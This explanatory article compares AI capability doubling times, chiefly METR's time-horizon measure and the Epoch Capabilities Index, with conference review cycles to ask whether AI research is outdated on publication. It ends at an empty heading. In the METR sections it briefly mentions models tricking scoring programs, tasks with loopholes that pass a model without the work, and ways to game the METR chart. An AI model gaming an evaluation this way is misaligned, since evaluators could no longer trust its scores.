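# AI capability doubling times and conference review cycles: is AI research out of date when it is published?

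## What the question compares

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest yearly meeting in machine learning, opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026. Researchers had to submit their full papers by 6 May, seven months before the conference, according to the NeurIPS calendar. AI companies kept releasing models throughout those months. A team that tested the best model on the market in April may therefore present a paper in December about a model that its developer has since replaced.

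Complaints about this gap are common. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, a news article from February 2026, said that a lot of the research people read about AI is already out of date when it comes out. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared a 2025 estimate from the research organisation METR, that the abilities of AI agents double about every seven months, with a conference cycle of nearly seven months from submission to presentation. They concluded that a study can be outdated by the time it appears.

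It makes sense to compare AI capability doubling times with conference review cycles, but whether the comparison shows that research is outdated when published depends on what a person means by "outdated" and "published". "Published" can refer to several dates, and "outdated" to several claims, some much stronger than others.

### Models, benchmarks and doubling times

An AI model is a computer program, usually one that has learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs such as text or predictions. Most of the relevant studies test large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text. A model is released when its developer lets other people use the trained version, whether in a chat product, through an interface for programmers or as a download.

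Model age is the number of days between a model's release and the publication of a study that tested it. Many studies test several models, and *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) and *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) both count from the newest. This can make a study seem more current than it is, because one that ran most of its analyses on an old model and added a recent model at the end gets a low model age.

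An AI agent plans how to reach a goal, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings, all with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating work to other agents as examples.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method. A model's score can change with the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use, the software around it and whether a reasoning mode is on. Together, these settings are called elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about what a model can do, made without saying how the testers elicited it, is a claim about only one test configuration.

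The same paper defines the frontier model, or most capable model, as the publicly available language model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at the time of a study's tests. The research group Epoch AI builds this index from many benchmarks so that models from different dates can be compared on a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The definition excludes models that a developer has built but not released. Which model counts as the frontier changes as better ones are released, so a study that tests the frontier model in spring can be some way behind the frontier by autumn.

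A doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. Suppose that in January the best agent can complete programming tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. The best agent will then manage two-hour tasks in July and four-hour tasks the following January. With a doubling time of T months, the quantity grows over t months by a factor of 2^(t/T). Over seven months, the task length in this example grows by a factor of 2^(7/6), or about 2.2.

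Task length and computing power can keep doubling, but a model that already answers 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly cannot double its score. A model that can handle tasks twice as long is also not twice as able in any everyday sense. A doctor who wants to know whether a model reads scans well learns little from hearing that it can now complete two-hour programming tasks instead of one-hour ones.

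### Conferences, journals and preprints

In most sciences, a finding counts as published when a journal prints it. In computer science, however, refereed conferences are generally more prestigious than journals, as *Computer Science Should Stay Young*, a viewpoint in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, points out. Researchers usually publish at a conference first and then sometimes publish a longer-lived version in a journal. *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination* describes that order, and its title gives a reason for having both. Speed was supposed to be a strength of conferences, which makes the complaint that AI research is out of date when published more pointed.

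*Choosing a venue*, a guide on the University of Washington's computer science site, calls the higher status of conferences partly a historical artifact, which perpetuates itself because the best researchers send their papers to the venues with the most status. In machine learning, the most prestigious venues include NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). According to Chen and colleagues, acceptance at one of them means that the community has recognised the work. An author may therefore have good reason to wait seven months for a conference even when people can read the paper without it.

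The wait comes from how these conferences handle papers. All authors submit by one deadline, and at NeurIPS they leave their names off because the review is anonymous on both sides. About three reviewers read each paper in full. Their scores, and the judgment of an area chair who oversees the discussion, determine whether it is accepted. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes this procedure as under severe load, with submissions to ICLR 2027 on course to exceed 60,000. After a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final version, for which the NeurIPS handbook (2026) allows one extra page. Authors whose papers are rejected must find another deadline, and Chen and colleagues observe that by then the work is often no longer novel enough to succeed.

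Journals have no common deadline. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, for instance, accept papers as their individual reviews finish.

The quickest route is the preprint, a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review, often on the server arXiv. A preprint can also be submitted to a conference. The 2026 NeurIPS paper template has a preprint option that restores the authors' names and prints "Preprint. Work in progress." at the foot of the page. Authors may distribute that version freely as long as they do not say which conference they submitted it to. The public can therefore read a paper with its authors' names while reviewers are still reading the anonymous copy. For a study released this way, the long review delays the conference's endorsement but hardly delays access.

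### The dates that can count as publication

A study can have at least four dates that could count as its publication date: when the authors post a preprint, when a conference or journal accepts the paper, when the publisher puts the final version online, and when someone presents the work. The order varies, and some studies skip a step.

The answer depends heavily on which of these dates is used. If a team tests a model released on 1 February 2026, then submits to NeurIPS and posts a preprint on the 6 May deadline, the model is 94 days old at that point. It is 235 days old when NeurIPS notifies authors of its decisions on 24 September, and 310 days old when the main conference begins in Sydney on 8 December. Counting to the conference therefore makes the same study look more than three times as stale as counting to the preprint.

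Real gaps can be far longer. In December 2026, NeurIPS (2026) is also hosting presentations of 88 papers that journals had already accepted. One is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues first posted as a preprint in October 2023. Anyone who first learns of it at the conference will do so more than three years after it was posted, though it has been free to read all along.

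Researchers who measure model age have to choose which date counts as publication. Gabashvili treats every appearance as a separate event, so a study's preprint and journal article each have their own date. For journal articles, the date is the first appearance online, since the issue that formally contains the article may carry a later date. For conference papers without a precise online date, researchers sometimes have to use the date of the conference. Gabashvili also records when a journal received the manuscript, to divide the model's age at publication into the time before and after the journal received it.

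The division is useful because a fast publisher can still publish old evidence. Iacono describes one paper that went online three days after acceptance, but the newest model in it was already about 287 days old.

### Three meanings of "outdated"

The Axios article uses an Oxford University study as its example. The study found that AI often gave wrong health advice, mostly because of how users asked their questions. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, pointed out that the study used only three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. Calling the study outdated could mean any of three things.

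"Out of date" could mean that a newer model exists. A list of release dates is enough to check this. Gabashvili counts a paper as overtaken if it was published at least one day after the release of a successor, meaning a newer model from the same developer or model family. The Oxford study was outdated by that test. The test is crude because, as Iacono notes, two models that are both 200 days old may be very different numbers of releases behind the newest models in their families, and those releases may be large or small.

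Calling a paper out of date could mean that a newer model would score differently, which is often a safe prediction. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% and its later GPT-5 scored 74.9%. Iacono, who cites both scores, warns that the two evaluations differed in more than the model, so the 41.7-point difference does not measure the effect of the model's age alone. A newer model may barely change the result on a task that older models already do almost perfectly. Scores can also shift without a new model if the developer adds web search to a product or routes some requests elsewhere without announcing it. It would take a new trial with real users to find out whether a newer model would change the Oxford study's results. The model might draw the missing details out of a confused user, or it might give the same bad advice more fluently.

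The third possibility is that the paper's conclusion no longer holds, which depends heavily on its wording. Iacono contrasts a sentence reporting that GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68% with one reporting that large language models achieve 68%. The first stays true whatever comes out later because it describes a dated observation, but the next release can falsify the second because it makes a claim about a changing population of models. Claim currency, Iacono's term for how well a conclusion is still supported after such changes, is distinct from the age of the model.

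The broad claim often appears only after the experiment is over. Gringras and Salahshoor sketch a hypothetical clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The measurement was sound, but the reader is still misled if better models, properly set up, can do the job.

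A newer model overturns a paper's conclusion only if it behaves differently on the task in question and the difference affects that conclusion. Suppose a paper reports that a model answers 60% of exam questions correctly and loses ten points when the questions contain an irrelevant detail. If a successor scores 80% but also loses ten points to irrelevant details, the headline score has changed, but the conclusion about distraction still holds. It is arguably stronger, since it now covers two models. Gringras and Salahshoor, whose audit measures how far published studies trail the best models, also caution that trailing the frontier does not make a study wrong.

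People easily confuse these meanings. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that a week after publication someone may come out with a system that "outperforms your result or invalidates your result". These are different outcomes. When another system beats a team's record score, the team loses the record and perhaps the chance of acceptance at the next conference, but the score it reported is still correct.

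Comparing a doubling time with a review cycle bears most directly on the first meaning. If abilities double while a paper is under review, better models must have appeared in the meantime, which is a reason, though not proof, to expect different scores. The comparison does not apply to the many machine learning papers that do not measure a current model. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* invites work on theory, optimization and probabilistic methods alongside work on language models. One of the journal papers at the December meeting proves that a standard learning algorithm converges under weaker assumptions than before, and new model releases do not affect that result.

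## How METR measures the doubling of AI task length

The seven-month doubling time that Chen and colleagues compared with the conference cycle comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR measures an AI agent by its 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, from November 2026, is about half as long.

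### Timing people and testing models

METR's original suite contained 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest take people about a second and the longest 30 hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples alone, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

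To find these times, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. One very slow attempt raises this mean less than it would raise an ordinary average. METR had no human times for 21 tasks and used researchers' estimates instead.

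METR then gives the tasks to AI models, which run as agents in software that gives them tools. In the original study, each agent attempted each task about eight times. A program scores every attempt, and METR converts the score to either a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the pass mark is roughly what a competent person achieves.

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. For each model, METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. The formula is

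p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. METR fits the other two numbers, h and β, to each model's successes and failures separately. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that the family does not dominate the result.

The formula is easier to read in the equivalent form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). When a task's length t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with h at one hour and β at 1 has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task.

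The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 15 minutes in this example. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 20 to 30 minutes.

Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its running results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

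Finally, METR calculates the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line, log h = a + b × d, where h is the horizon and d is the release date in days. The horizon doubles each time log h rises by log 2, so the doubling time is (log 2)/b days.

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings in about six years. This works out to about one doubling every six months, but o3 was well above the trend line for all the models. From that line, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days. Their 95% confidence interval was 166 to 240 days, based on 10,000 reruns of the analysis with random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts. Using 80% horizons instead of 50% horizons gave almost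 the same doubling time, 204 days.

METR says testing a new model takes at least one to two weeks, partly because reviewers have to check for attempts in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR also skips some releases, so its chart is not a complete record of the best models.

### From seven months to under four

In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite with the one described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, for a total of 228. Most of the tasks it altered or removed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different testing software, which made only a small difference to the results.

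METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured. The table shows the doubling times, in days, that METR calculated from each suite, with 95% intervals where it gave them.

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The estimated doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It reused their old horizons, which set the early end of the trend line. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55% longer, which made the line steeper. METR thinks that the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, and that the two suites therefore measure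 slightly different trends.

The estimated doubling time depends more on the starting date than on the task suite. On Time Horizon 1.1, it is 197 days for models since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. If growth has sped up, the longer trend averages a slow period with a fast one, and the recent figure is the better guide to how much AI changed during a review in 2026. In a January note on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa still called a doubling every six to seven months the long-run trend (METR, 2026). He also wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, which works out to one doubling about every three and a half months.

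The newest estimate is close to that pace, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November). At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold when they double every seven months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

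The doubling times of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months come from different task suites and cover different periods, so they should not be read as steady acceleration. The latest figure, 3.6 months, is about 110 days, which is between the January figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024. The November estimate therefore does not show that growth sped up again during 2026, but it does confirm that the original seven months is too long for recent models.

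### Too few long tasks

METR can estimate a model's horizon well only if its suite contains plenty of tasks that the model fails. The best models now solve most of the tasks, so the estimate of where the curve crosses 50% depends on the few they fail.

The intervals for single models are wide. On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than 21 hours. The added tasks narrowed this to between about 3 and 12 hours. The interval for the later Claude Opus 4.6 was wider again, at roughly 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite.

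The remedy is to write longer tasks, but people have to do them first. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR has mostly relied on estimates of how long the long tasks take people. People had completed only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 under timed conditions.

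METR has so few long tasks that the choice of tasks strongly affects the horizon it measures. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, notes that METR had only a handful of tasks between two and four hours long and that most of them came from cybersecurity contests. A developer could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training it on such contests, even if the model got no better at ordinary programming.

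In a March note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry tested how much the results depend on particular tasks. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Without the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that difference came from five RE-Bench tasks, which are eight-hour problems in machine learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be good at this kind of problem in general, so its scores may well be genuine.

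Barry also found that a model's 50% horizon can get shorter when the model does better. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When Barry changed the data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon.

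Until March 2026, METR's own calculations contained a related mistake, a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The human task times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be too high by chance, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though Barry is very unsure of the size. Nearly all the reasonable alternatives Barry tried gave results within METR's published intervals. This is somewhat reassuring, but expected because the intervals are so wide.

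### Why the doubling time is steadier than the horizons

A doubling time depends on the ratios between models' horizons, so many errors in the individual horizons cancel out. Suppose METR's contractors are slow, and a typical expert would need only half the recorded time for every task. Every model's horizon should then be half as long. On a logarithmic chart, this correction moves every point down by the same distance, so the slope of the line and the doubling time stay the same.

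METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong on 29 November, allowed for uncertainty in these times, including uncertainty from having few or no attempts at a task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The horizons moved much more. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR drops failed human attempts because, as Kwa had explained, people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if somebody gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than the successful times suggest. Counting the failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, while Barry's correction for noise shortens them, so it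 is hard to say whether METR's figures are too long or too short, if they are wrong.

Percentage errors that grow with task length change the estimated doubling time. Suppose the true length of a task is proportional to t^k, where t is METR's estimate. The logarithm of each corrected horizon is then k times the original logarithm plus a constant, so the trend line is k times as steep and the doubling time is 1/k times as long. If k is 0.9, because METR overestimates long tasks more than short ones, a doubling time of 200 days becomes about 222 days.

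This could have happened in two ways. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look too short and growth look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data. Researchers may also misjudge how long the untimed long tasks take. Tom Cunningham of METR raised this possibility, and Kwa accepts that it could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

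An error of this kind may have affected Kwa and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified. They found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the benchmark's time estimates are too low for its easier problems, which would exaggerate the range of task lengths and make progress look faster.

A different doubt is whether all doublings are equally hard. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that going from three minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, an October reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption. Their simpler model is

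log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log t),

where α is the ability of the AI and f is a flexible curve that may rise at different speeds but can never fall. All the AIs share the same f, so it shows how human time translates into difficulty for AIs in general.

They fitted this to 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The curve f was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks of these lengths are about equally hard for an AI, so one that gets good enough for the three-minute tasks will soon manage most of the 30-minute ones. The step from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, though the two look equal on METR's chart.

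To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families of tasks into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. Both their simpler model and a more elaborate one did better than the straight-line version on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, which belong to the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest AIs, the methods give nearly the same results.

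Their result may partly explain the faster doubling times above, because the estimates since 2023 start in the flat region, with GPT-4's horizon of about three and a half minutes on the newer suite. Models crossing this easy region can't explain the growth from two hours to 12, where f is close to straight again.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The AI abilities (α) in their more elaborate model matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly once put on the same scale. METR's chart may therefore track general ability at software tasks well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect tasks longer than a day to follow the straight line, so METR's new, longer tasks need the same check.

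METR's data are less reliable for forecasting than for describing past growth. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four growth curves to Time Horizon 1.1. The curves matched the measurements equally well but gave very different forecasts. People at METR also have trouble forecasting. A METR employee who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence made predictions on 14 January about AI progress in 2026, and a month later thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative.

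### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's chart of AI progress is one of the most widely shared. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people post it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR makes a much narrower claim, and several common readings of the chart are wrong.

An agent with a ten-hour horizon has a 50% success rate on tasks that take people ten hours. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. But a 50% success rate is far too low for much real work, so an employer can't hand over just any ten-hour job. The people METR times also come to each task without background knowledge, as a new contractor would. When Kwa and colleagues took some real programming jobs from METR's own code, contractors needed five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times but were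 lower than expected from the maintainers' times.

Horizons also differ between fields. Kwa reports that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate. A higher price should mean more hours of work, and Kwa does not know why the success rate is unrelated to it.

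Every task in the original suite also had an answer that a program could check. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the developer rewards the successful ones, which is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded. Horizons may therefore be longer on checkable tasks than on other work.

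In METR's first study of task length, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, and they struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to find information for themselves. But performance improved at a similar rate on both. This finding matters more for the doubling time, because a constant handicap shortens the tasks models can complete without changing how fast that length doubles. Even the messier tasks were tidy compared with an ordinary job, because a program had to be able to score them.

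The November 2026 update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the lack of useful designs, unless the bar is low. Nobody yet has a doubling time for tasks that require judgement to compare with the 3.6 months, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

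*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those that OpenAI and Google reported for real tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Because the extrapolated horizons are projections from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, these ratios do not show that METR's measurements are wrong. The companies' horizons could also be much shorter than the projected ones and still double at the same rate. However, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. If that continues, 3.6 months is too short a doubling time for everyday research work, but four months of records from one company are limited evidence.

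## How fast other measures of AI ability change

Most studies of AI report the percentage of questions a model answered correctly, not the length of the tasks it can complete, so readers cannot directly infer from METR's doubling time how soon a result will be out of date. Percentages change at their own rates, which depend partly on how one calculates them.

### Scores, errors and odds

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of subjects from genetics to international law. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The score almost doubled between the two models, but it can't double again because the maximum is 100%.

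The error rate has no such limit, at least on a test without faulty questions. It halves when a score rises from 80% to 90%, again at 95%, and again at 97.5%. The odds of success, p/(1 − p) for a score of p, can also keep doubling. They are 1 at a score of 50%, 2 at 67%, 4 at 80%, 8 at 89% and 16 at 94%. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the odds on MMLU rose from 0.78 to 6.4, or about three doublings in three years.

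The choice between these quantities greatly affects the doubling or halving time. Humanity's Last Exam is a harder successor to MMLU, released in early 2025. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 13.4%, and by April 2026 the leader was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 44.7%. The last column below gives each quantity's doubling or halving time, calculated from these two scores and the models' release dates, almost 13 months apart.

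| Quantity | o3-mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 13.4% | 44.7% | 7.3 months |
| Odds of success | 0.15 | 0.81 | 5.3 months |
| Share wrong | 86.6% | 55.3% | 19.5 months |

Quoting the error rate instead of the odds can make progress look slower. Near the top of a benchmark, though, the error rate falls about as fast as the odds rise, while the score barely moves. "Performance doubles every seven months" therefore means little unless the speaker says which measure doubles. The odds are usually the best choice because they treat successes and failures alike and work for both very low and very high scores.

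### When a benchmark wears out

Once models have solved nearly every question on a test, no way of counting their progress helps. On a test of 200 questions, a model that scores 98% makes a third fewer errors than one that scores 97%, but the difference is only two questions, which could easily be due to luck.

Faulty questions make this worse. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so Lee puts the highest score a model can honestly reach at around 93%. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, with 28% fewer wrong answers than GPT-4. But if both models missed every faulty question, GPT-4.1 made less than half as many mistakes as GPT-4 on the sound ones. Whether progress looks modest or rapid therefore depends on how many of the faulty questions each model is assumed to have missed. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

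Benchmarks besides MMLU also contain invalid questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found them on several well-known benchmarks, at rates from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When a large share of a benchmark's answers are doubtful, the last few points of a score can reflect how well a model matches the answer key rather than how well it does mathematics.

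According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to show which is better. A researcher who picks an established benchmark may find it nearly saturated by the time the paper appears.

### Other kinds of task

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares fields by converting nine benchmarks into METR's unit, the time people need for a task. The fields included science questions, mathematics contests, operating a computer and self-driving cars. The median doubling time was about four months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months. In a year, the length of task that models can complete grows about 28-fold at the fastest rate, eightfold at the median and 1.6-fold at the slowest.

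The results of a paper on a slowly improving ability therefore take much longer to look out of date. But these nine estimates are well over a year old. METR's estimate of the doubling time for software has since become much shorter, and the others may have changed too.

*TasteVal* (October 2026) provides a newer estimate, of how well models choose experiments. It gave models eight open problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent ran them, so that a model could not do well just by being good at programming. Twenty-four human researchers worked on the same problems with the same budgets. The result is a compute multiplier, which compares how efficiently models and people use computing power for their experiments.

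Across 20 models released since 2023, this multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. The faster rate covers less than a year, so it rests on about three doublings. The problems were also easy to score and small enough to run on a single chip. Most of the gains came from fairly shallow optimization rather than new ideas, and *TasteVal* did not test whether the models could pick a problem worth working on. However, the best agent cost about a thirtieth as much as the human experts, and *TasteVal* made only a limited effort to get the best performance out of the models, so they might do better with more.

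Cyber security also shows signs of rapid change, but they are harder to turn into a rate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. This was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself. A doubling time can't be calculated from one jump, and the number of disclosures depends on how many people used the model to check their code as well as on how good it was.

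### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To combine scores from many benchmarks, the ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach. The model's expected score p on a benchmark is

p = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as models improve.

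Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without deciding in advance which benchmarks are harder. If models that did well on an old benchmark do badly on a new one, the new one gets a higher difficulty. A 2026 model can therefore be placed on the same scale as GPT-4 even if the two have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect them. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment, to be included in the index.

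The calculation leaves open where the scale starts and how large a point is, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as two fixed temperatures define a thermometer's degrees. Zero on this scale does not mean an absence of ability, so the 20-point gap does not make GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the same reason, the ECI has no doubling time, and its rise is measured in points per year.

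The latest measured rate is 14 points a year, which Epoch AI got by fitting a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. For earlier models that don't do this, the rate was 6 points a year. In an older estimate, Epoch AI split the data at April 2024 instead and found about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after. The rates depend on where the data is split, but both estimates show a large speed-up.

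Records also fall more often. GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The 13 reasoning models replaced one another every 53 days on average, so the model tested in a study can stop being the best within two months, though it is much less likely to stop being broadly similar to the best in that time. For example, Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 by less than one point, and the 90% interval for its score ran from about 159 to 166. At 14 points a year, the width of that interval equals more than five months of progress.

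The same gain in points has very different effects on different benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which have the same difficulty but different slopes. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. At the current rate, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. The odds of success therefore double about every seven and a half months on WeirdML and every three months on ARC-AGI, although models' general capability grows at the same rate in both cases.

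The same formula describes saturation, where a small gain in score near the top of a benchmark can require a larger increase on the index than a big gain in the middle. On ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 75% takes about five index points, while going from 95% to 99% takes about eight.

According to Epoch AI's FAQ, five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means one doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's January estimate for models since 2023.

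### Where progress has sped up

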